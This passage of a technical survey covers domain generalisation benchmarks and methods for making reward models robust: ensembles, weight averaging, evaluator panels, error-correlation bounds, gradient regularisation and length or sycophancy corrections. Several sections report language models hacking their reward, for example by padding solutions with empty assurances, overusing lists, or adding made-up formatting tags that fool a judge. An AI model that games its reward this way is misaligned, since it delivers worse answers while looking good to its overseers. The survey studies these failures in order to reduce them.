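Most of Fishr's lead over ordinary training comes from the coloured digits, where it scored 68.8% against 57.8%. Without that dataset, the lead is 0.6 points. Fishr matched or beat ordinary training on every dataset, and on PACS it added only 2.7% to the training time.

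### Benchmarks since DomainBed

Later comparisons have mostly confirmed that ordinary training is hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared methods on motion-sensor data instead of photographs. In one of its two test settings, no alternative objective was significantly better than ordinary training and several were significantly worse. In the other, none differed significantly. The best alternative was again ERM++, but its 0.8-point gain could be chance.

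Some evidence also suggests that the penalties don't always have their intended effect on large networks. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) tracked the angles between gradients from different domains and found that, late in training, they were about the same with Fishr as with ordinary training. Fishr matches the variance of the gradients, which it can do without aligning their directions.

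In theory, it is still possible to improve on ordinary training, which pools the data from all domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of two rules, one with a 30% error rate in every domain and one with no errors in half of the domains and a 50% error rate in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is only 25%, although it is no better than guessing in half of the domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that pooling is also suboptimal in some cases where the relationship between inputs and labels differs between domains. Its remedy is to include the domain as an input to the model, so the domain must be known at prediction time.

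### What real and planted shifts can reveal

DomainBed tests whether a method helps on data that nobody designed to suit it. The network is pretrained, the domains differ in many ways at once, and the developer has to choose settings without test labels. In a planted-shortcut experiment, a penalty can look successful because the researchers knew which feature would fail and tuned the penalty accordingly. On the coloured digits, for example, the gain disappeared under a realistic rule for choosing settings.

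DomainBed results give little indication of why a model fails. When a network trained on photographs misclassifies a sketch of a dog, it may have relied on a background that is missing from the sketch, or it may never have learned what a sketched dog looks like. Avoiding shortcuts would help only in the first case. Ramé and colleagues describe most of DomainBed's real datasets as examples of the second, because they introduce new kinds of images rather than reverse correlations. Small gains on them are therefore weak evidence about whether a penalty can remove a shortcut.

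The best possible score on these benchmarks is also unknown, whereas on the coloured digits it is 75% by construction. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons. A developer who needed to classify cartoons could more easily label a few examples.

### Combining ordinary networks

The collages of Teney and colleagues made random ensembles look useless, because all 32 ordinary models relied on the digit. On real photographs, networks that differ only in their random seeds do learn usefully different features. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained several copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and joined the outputs of their last hidden layers into one long list of features. They then trained a linear classifier on these features for a new task, such as identifying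 species in the iNaturalist photographs:

| Source of the features | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained together as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
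| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

Four separately trained networks were about as good as the wide network on ImageNet itself and almost eight points better on iNaturalist, with a quarter of the parameters. The same four networks did worse when trained together, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Zhang and Bottou's explanation resembles gradient starvation. Once a network has one feature that predicts the training labels, a second feature with the same information no longer lowers the loss, so there is little pressure to keep it. Another run may keep the second feature and drop the first. Both networks then do equally well on the training task, but one may do much better on a new task, and nobody knows in advance which one.

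Regularisation can make this worse. In a smaller test, weight decay raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier built on its features from 49.7% to 29.2%. Weight decay can thus remove spare features, even though it favours spreading weight evenly among features of equal size.

These classifiers learned from labelled examples of the new task, so they could select the features that worked for it. The results show that separate networks preserve more information, but they don't show that averaging the networks' predictions avoids shortcuts. The results also concern images, and in Yunis's language-model experiments, penalties meant to add diversity did no better than using different random seeds.

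### Averaging models with different shortcuts

Averaging models can help even if every model uses a shortcut. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin and colleagues (2024) found many images that two models each got wrong but their combination got right. They argue that combining models with different shortcuts weakens the influence of each shortcut.

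With three classes, averaging two wrong models can give the right answer. Suppose the first model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and one wrong class 0.6, while the second gives the correct class 0.4 and the other wrong class 0.6. Their average gives the correct class 0.4 and each wrong class 0.3. The models share evidence for the correct class but not for the wrong ones. Averaging can't correct two wrong models when there are only two classes, because if both give the correct class less than half, so does their average.

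With two classes, averaging can still help when the models are wrong on different inputs. Suppose every model gives the intended feature a weight of 1 and its own shortcut a weight of 1.5, and each shortcut reverses on 20% of new inputs. A single model is wrong whenever its shortcut reverses. An average of several models is wrong only if more than five sixths of their shortcuts reverse on the same input:

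| Error rate | 1 model | 3 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts reverse independently | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Shortcuts reverse independently, no model uses the intended feature | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| All shortcuts reverse together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The second row shows that a majority vote over independent shortcuts can be useful even without the intended feature, as long as each shortcut is right more than half the time. If each shortcut were instead reversed on 60% of inputs, a majority vote of three would be wrong 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for one alone.

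In their main example, Lin and colleagues average the weights of a pretrained image model and a fine-tuned version of it, a technique researchers have also adapted to reward models. The benefit depends entirely on the models' shortcuts being independent. Reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share some shortcuts, such as length, and the last row applies to those.

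## Reward model ensembles under optimisation

It is harder to make reward models err independently, because a language model trained against an ensemble can learn to write answers that every reward model in it overrates.

### Optimising against one judge and measuring with another

To test a reward model or ensemble under optimisation, researchers train a language model against its score, called the proxy reward, or use that score to select answers. They also score the same answers with a separate, better judge. Both scores usually rise at first. With more optimisation, the proxy reward may keep rising while the judge's score falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

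People would be the natural second judge, but they are expensive, so most studies use a larger "gold" reward model instead. Researchers then plot both scores against the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ selection, this is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8.4 for 12,500.

### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of an ensemble's members:

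$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The third rule, uncertainty weighting, subtracts a multiple of the variance between members. Suppose five reward models score three answers, and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
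|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools one model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fools no model | 1.5 | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fools all five | 1 | 6 from each | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second, although the second is better. The other two rules order this pair correctly, but all three rank the third answer highest.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained five proxy reward models on these labels, starting from the same pretrained network and varying only the random seed. Most of the proxies had 44 million parameters. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between raters.

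Under best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Selecting by the ensemble's worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score produced no overoptimisation, while selecting by its mean score produced some when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final language model much worse.

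A much smaller experiment shows how averaging can help. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. They learned a reward function from comparisons of the agent's behaviour, then used it to train new agents from scratch. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the mean of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agent had rarely visited the other room, so the networks had little data about it and sometimes gave it high scores. These errors differed between networks, and averaging reduced them.

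In Coste and colleagues' set-up, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, and the label noise was random, so the labels had no systematic bias that the judge lacked. This favours ensembles, because human raters can have such a bias, for example towards length, and every member of an ensemble can learn it.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data for two of their three tasks. They also varied the models more, by pretraining five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, each with a different random seed. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

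Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make the ensemble members' scores comparable. Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. If one member scores every answer five points lower than the others do, the worst-case rule will always use that member's score. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all members towards the same zero point.

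The first judge was a larger T5 reward model. For summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ selection with the largest proxies, it preferred the chosen summary to the starting model's in the following share of cases:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models that differ in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models that differ from pretraining onward | 90.0% |

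The rules for combining scores performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score often fell while the proxy reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward.

The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it could share their errors. A second judge, the language model PaLM 2 prompted to compare two answers, was not trained on those data. The ensembles also did better under this judge, but it detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge did. A judge trained on the same data as the proxies can therefore make an ensemble look safer than it is.

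Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that reinforcement learning had exaggerated. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Training against a single member gave the same result for three of the five members. A simple check for correlation with the labels would not have found this pattern, because lists were equally common in both groups of answers.

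Training for summary quality also doubled the length of summaries and of the longest passage they shared with the original text. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, and even the more varied ensembles did little to prevent this. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between ensemble members is useful near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

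Evidence from language models suggests that early differences between ensemble members matter. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split training runs at different points and let the copies continue on differently ordered data. The later the split, the less the copies disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. Disagreement also fell with model size $N$, roughly as $N^{-0.08}$ to $N^{-0.20}$, so a tenfold larger model would have 17% to 37% less of it. The members' shared error fell faster, which suggests that disagreement reveals a growing share of the error as models get larger. However, part of the shared error in text prediction comes from limited model capacity, whereas shared error in a reward model can also come from bias in its raters' labels, which a larger model would not remove.

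### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computation to score an answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by averaging the weights $\phi_i$ of $M$ reward models into one model:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Averaging the reward models' weights works because the models all start from the same pretrained network and stay fairly close to it. In unrelated networks, the same neuron can have a different function in each, so averaging their weights would normally produce a useless network. The researchers varied the reward models by changing the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout rate and the fine-tuning checkpoint from which each started.

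If only a few models in an ensemble have learned a feature, averaging the models' weights shrinks its contribution more than averaging their scores does. Suppose a network detects a feature with weight $u$ and passes it on with weight $w$, so that the feature contributes $uw$ to the score. If all ten models in an ensemble have $u = w = 1$, either kind of averaging leaves the contribution at 1. If only one model does and the other nine have zeros, averaging the scores reduces the contribution to 0.1, and averaging the weights reduces it to $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Weight averaging therefore suppresses what a single run has memorised, such as a mislabelled pair, but preserves a shortcut that every run has learned.

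Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of forum posts, using preference labels from a large language model. During reinforcement learning, the second judge's score rose and then fell with both single and averaged reward models. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the peak and delayed the fall. A language model trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The same procedure labelled the training data and judged these comparisons, so the test could not detect a bias in the labels.

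Weight averaging takes less compute than running an ensemble, but it requires models that share the same pretraining. It therefore can't use separate pretraining, the source of diversity that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best results.

A more recent variant puts the diversity inside one network. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of each layer into eight "experts", one always active and the other seven used selectively. They trained the network on preference data, then merged the experts into an ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, versions that had used four or six selective experts at a time before merging generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or any of Coste and colleagues' three rules. Their gold scores still declined after peaking. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the proxies,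 an overlap that left some reward hacking undetected by Eisenstein and colleagues' first judge.

### A panel of different language models

The members of these ensembles had the same architecture and similar training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried a more varied panel on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Every problem has a known answer, so they didn't need a gold reward model.

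In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, was trained without seeing the correct answers. After each solution, an evaluator model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When Qwen3-4B evaluated its own solutions, their accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be right, or repeated the final answer many times.

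The researchers then averaged the rewards from Qwen3-4B and three models from other developers, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed again. The language model had learned to produce empty forms of reasoning that most of the reward models scored highly.

This happened even though averaging logarithms gives a single low probability a lot of influence. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the average reward is $-1.16$, which is lower than the $-0.69$ that results when all four put it at 0.5. A solution therefore had to get a high probability of "Yes" from nearly every evaluator to earn a high reward.

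Including the correct answer in a small share of the evaluation prompts helped more than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included it in 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The evaluators were general language models answering a question, and reward models trained on preferences may share fewer weaknesses. Still, the errors of these four models were not independent, even though the models had different developers and were pretrained separately.

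### How much error averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these results in terms of the correlation between the judges' errors. Suppose $J$ judges score an answer of true quality $q$, and judge $j$ gives it $r_j = q + e_j$. Each error $e_j$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ over the possible answers to a prompt, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

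$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

As $J$ grows, the first term disappears and the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

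At $\rho = 0.5$, ten judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, with an upper limit of two however many judges are added.

When $\rho$ is positive, each error can be split into a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ specific to judge $j$, with variances $\rho\sigma^2$ and $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Disagreement, the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, depends only on the second part, because $q$ and $c$ cancel when the mean is subtracted. Its expected value is

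$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

Uncertainty weighting penalises disagreement between reward models, so it can only penalise errors that some of them don't make. If all the reward models overrate lists equally, their inflated scores will match and there will be no penalty.

Researchers also can't measure the shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge gives an answer one point more when it is a list. Lists may be one point better, or all the judges may overrate them by one point. The scores and the disagreement between judges would be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem arises for any shared error that varies between answers, so measuring it requires outside evidence or further assumptions. The known answers in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment provided such evidence.

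### What a search can exploit

Variance describes typical errors, but best-of-$K$ selection looks for extreme ones. Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the average errors on $K$ candidate answers, each Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$. For any $t > 0$, the largest $e^{t z_k}$ is no larger than the sum of all of them, and the expected value of each is $e^{t^2 v/2}$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{1}{t}\log\big(K e^{t^2 v/2}\big) = \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

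The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The ensemble can't overrate the selected answer by more than the largest error among the candidates, so this is also a bound on the expected overstatement. For $\sigma = 1$ and $K = 16$, it gives the values below. The last column shows the expected largest error when the errors on different candidates are independent:

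| Judges | Variance $v$ | Bound | Expected largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.35 | 1.77 |
| 10, correlation 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| 100, correlation 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 10, independent | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The theoretical case for diversity among reward models is that making ten correlated judges independent would lower the bound by a full point, while adding ninety more correlated judges would lower it by only 0.07.

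The search can also pass over a better candidate. This happens only if the ensemble overrates the winner relative to the better candidate by at least the difference in their true quality, so the expected loss of quality is at most twice the bound. In simulations with Gaussian errors, the loss never exceeded 12% of this limit. One reason is that the candidate with the largest error often doesn't have the highest total score.

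The bound applies to candidates from a fixed source. Reinforcement learning changes the source, so the variance and correlation a developer measured beforehand may no longer hold. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved after each adaptation. They exclude training in which that condition can fail, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an ordinary reinforcement learning run.

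### Audits with real judges

Afrin and Shihab also measured the errors of actual reward models, using five of them from three model families. Two small language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt, the panel chose one, and a reward model from a fourth family served as the measure of quality. The results for 200 test prompts, in standardised units, were:

| Answers written by | Judges | Effective number | Overstatement of chosen answer | Loss of quality against best candidate |
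|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four judges from three families were equivalent to about one and a half independent judges, which corresponds to an average error correlation slightly above 0.5. The panels overstated quality much less than the single judge but were only a little better at finding good answers.

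These correlations may be too high, because the fourth family's reward model makes errors too. If its error has variance $\tau^2$, subtracting its scores from the judges' scores adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and every covariance. If five judges had independent errors of variance 1 and $\tau^2$ were also 1, their errors would appear to have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. A second outside judge with independent errors would solve this, but good ones are hard to find. The researchers compared two outside judges from different families and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic problems and $-0.21$ on open-ended prompts.

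Another audit avoided the problem by checking solutions against the exact answers to 120 GSM8K questions. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each question, about 3% of them correct. Selecting by the mean score of all five reward models gave a correct solution for 10.0% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model. The worst-case rule, uncertainty weighting and weights based on the measured covariances all reached 10.8%, too close to the mean's result to count as an improvement. About 37% of the questions had at least one correct solution, so every rule selected a wrong solution for most of the questions where a correct one was available.

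Panels of five judges chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, averaged over all possible panels (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The benefit seems real but small, and it comes from a single task with few correct answers.

### A theorem that predicts convergence

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove that when a language model maximises the average of $n$ reward models under a KL penalty, its expected true reward approaches that of a model trained on the true reward $r^*$, with a gap that shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$.

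The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution of training runs, that all rewards are bounded, and that for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x, y)\big] = r^*(x, y)$$

As members are added, the ensemble's average score converges to the true reward only if the members' errors average to zero across training runs on each individual answer. If raters favour length and every training run learns this preference, the ensemble instead converges to a score that is too high for long answers.

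Suppose each reward model overrates long answers by 0.5 points and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error of the mean, as a root mean square, is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

This is 1.12 for one model, 0.59 for ten and 0.51 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.5.

The theorem thus agrees with Afrin and Shihab's formula, which also gives an error proportional to $J^{-1/2}$ when $\rho = 0$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues state the assumption and leave systematic biases to future work. Their experiments test other parts of their theory, so they provide no evidence on whether real reward models meet this assumption. Eisenstein and colleagues' lists and the failed panel on GSM8K are evidence that real reward models often don't.

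### Has anyone penalised shared features in reward models?

If correlated errors are the problem, an obvious step is to train several reward models with a penalty for relying on the same features of an answer, similar to the penalty Teney and colleagues used on image classifiers. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest is by Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a network's pretrained weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction $BA$ to selected weight matrices. The rows of $A$ determine which directions in the activations the correction reads. Zhai and colleagues trained several such corrections on one language model, stacked their $A$ matrices into one tall matrix, and rewarded a high value of

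$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}$$

The ratio divides the sum of the matrix's singular values by the square root of the sum of their squares. For two members that each use a single direction with equal strength, it is 1 if the directions are the same and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores from the reward. They reported better uncertainty estimates and less overoptimisation.

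This penalty has the same weakness as the gradient-alignment penalty when a representation contains copies of a shortcut. Two members can both rely on length, using perpendicular directions, and still reach the highest possible ratio. The members also share all of their pretraining.

Other work has made ensemble members differ in other ways. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving built an early language reward ensemble by copying one pretrained model, giving each copy a new final layer and training each on a random half of the comparisons. Afrin and Shihab report that using this ensemble's disagreement to choose new examples to label worked no better than choosing them at random. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) warns that members may lose much of their diversity if they share one transformer.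 *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) adds reward models one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining gap between the ensemble's votes and those of human raters. The resulting models ranked answers in clearly different ways, but the aim was to represent people who disagree, and the training objective had no term penalising shared features.

A feature penalty would not necessarily help, because it may push some members towards worse features. Take ten judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, whose average error has a variance of 0.55. If a penalty reduced the correlation to 0.2 but doubled each judge's error variance, the result would be

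$$2\,(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.56$$

and the ensemble would be no better than before.

The rule for combining scores would also matter. In the $(3y, y)$ example, call the first feature length and the second quality. Ordinary training gives weights of $(0.3, 0.1)$. The gradient-alignment penalty can turn two such models into $(0.6, -0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$, which fit the training data equally well. They would score new answers as follows:

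| Length and quality of the answer | Ordinary model | Mean of the diverse pair | Lower score of the diverse pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), a typical good answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (30, 1), ten times the length | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| (3, 2), twice the quality | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The mean is again no better than the ordinary model. The lower score gives no reward for extra length, because the second model ignores length. But it also penalises an improvement in quality alone, because the first model has a negative weight on quality. In this example, diverse reward models protect against padding only when a conservative rule combines them, and that rule also makes the reward less useful.

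*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes this conservative approach without a finite ensemble. Its method trains the policy to do well under every reward function that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. A developer doesn't have to produce diverse reward models but has to decide how strong that correlation is.

### Regularising the policy instead

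Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model alone and change how the language model learns from it. If $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy reward of a language model with weights $\phi$, they maximise

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

This penalty acts on the gradient of the reward with respect to the language model's weights, rather than with respect to the input as in the classifier penalties. It favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward.

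The argument for it is that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. Suppose the true reward differs by at most $L\delta$ between answers that lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other. If $P$ is the probability that two sampled answers are this close but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward, with $K > L\delta$, then the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the true reward's by at least

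$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function again. Ackermann and colleagues also show that flat regions limit $P$, but only for policies that produce Gaussian-distributed actions. Text has no such distribution and no obvious measure of distance, so for language models the support is mainly experimental.

They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions with a learned reward model, and on GSM8K with another language model as judge. The first three rows give win rates against reference answers, and the last two give accuracy:

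| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger GSM8K model was 37.5% accurate before training, so optimising against the judge without a penalty removed nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. The smaller model began adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags to its answers, which led the judge to overrate them even though it had the correct answer. The gradient grew as this began.

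The method needs no additional reward models and little extra computation. In one set of experiments, it lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The instruction results are less independent than the GSM8K ones, because the same language model supplied the preference labels, determined when training stopped and evaluated the final answers.

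The gradient penalty addresses a different kind of error from the one that ensembles fail to correct. Extra brackets that cause a judge to make errors may form a narrow peak in the reward, which the penalty discourages. If a reward model gives every list a similar bonus, the inflated scores cover a broad region, and small changes to a list would not remove the bonus. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour such flat but incorrect regions and even cause reward hacking there, although they did not see this in their experiments.

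## Reward models corrected for named biases

If every reward model in an ensemble gives responses an undeserved bonus for using lists, averaging their scores keeps the bonus. A developer who knows about the bonus can subtract it from the score, change the training pairs, or train the network to ignore list formatting. Unlike a diversity penalty, these corrections require the developer to know which feature is wrong and usually to have a way to measure it.

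### Subtracting a feature from the score

The simplest correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. Lamparth and colleagues define a standard version. The developer measures several features of each answer, $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$, such as length and expressed confidence, on a fixed set of test answers. Regressing the reward $r$ on these features gives a coefficient for each, and the correction subtracts the unwanted feature's share:

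$$\mathbf{g} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r], \qquad r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the test answers, the corrected reward has a coefficient of zero for feature $i$ and unchanged coefficients for the rest.

A regression coefficient measures correlation rather than reliance, and can depend on which answers the developer tests. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the reward included the square of length. When the test answers had the same average length as the language model's own, the coefficient was 1.0, and subtracting length lowered the true reward by 0.10. When the test answers were 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the coefficient was −1.4, and the correction raised the true reward by 0.14.

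Published methods differ mainly in how they estimate what to subtract. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe to detect sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user, and subtracted its output from the reward. With one of their two reward models, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy under the original reward and reduced it under the corrected reward. They didn't measure whether the answers were otherwise good.

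ArmoRM, a reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), scores responses separately on named criteria. It subtracts enough of a verbosity score from each criterion's score to remove the rank correlation between the two, then combines the adjusted scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Because of those weights, the final score can still be correlated with verbosity.

A correction can also fail when it pools answers from different prompts. Suppose one prompt gets answers of 80 and 120 tokens, both with a reward of 1, and a harder prompt gets answers of 280 and 320 tokens, both with a reward of 3. The reward model doesn't favour the longer answer to either prompt. But a regression of reward on length across all four answers gives a slope of about 0.0096 points per token. Subtracting that amount for each token makes the longer answer to each prompt score about 0.4 points lower than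 the shorter one, which introduces a bias against longer answers.

Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in a published method. They generated 64 answers per prompt with a small Llama model and let five reward models choose the best, with and without two length corrections. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all prompts and subtracts it. The other, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's activations that separates them, and removes it. The win rates below compare the chosen answers with those the uncorrected model chose, adjusted for length:

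| Reward model | Length correlation within prompts, uncorrected | With curve | With probe | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
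| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

With all prompts pooled, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, where the selection takes place, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The probe brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models and improved the answers for four. The fifth, the Allen model, already slightly preferred short answers. Removing that preference made its choices worse, so a reward that ignores length isn't always best.

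### Changing the training pairs

A developer can also add training pairs that contradict the shortcut. Suppose the developer pads some answers without adding content and labels each padded answer as tied with the original. If length has weight $b$ and padding adds one unit, the loss on such a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-b)$$

which is lowest at $b = 0$, so these pairs push the weight on length towards zero.

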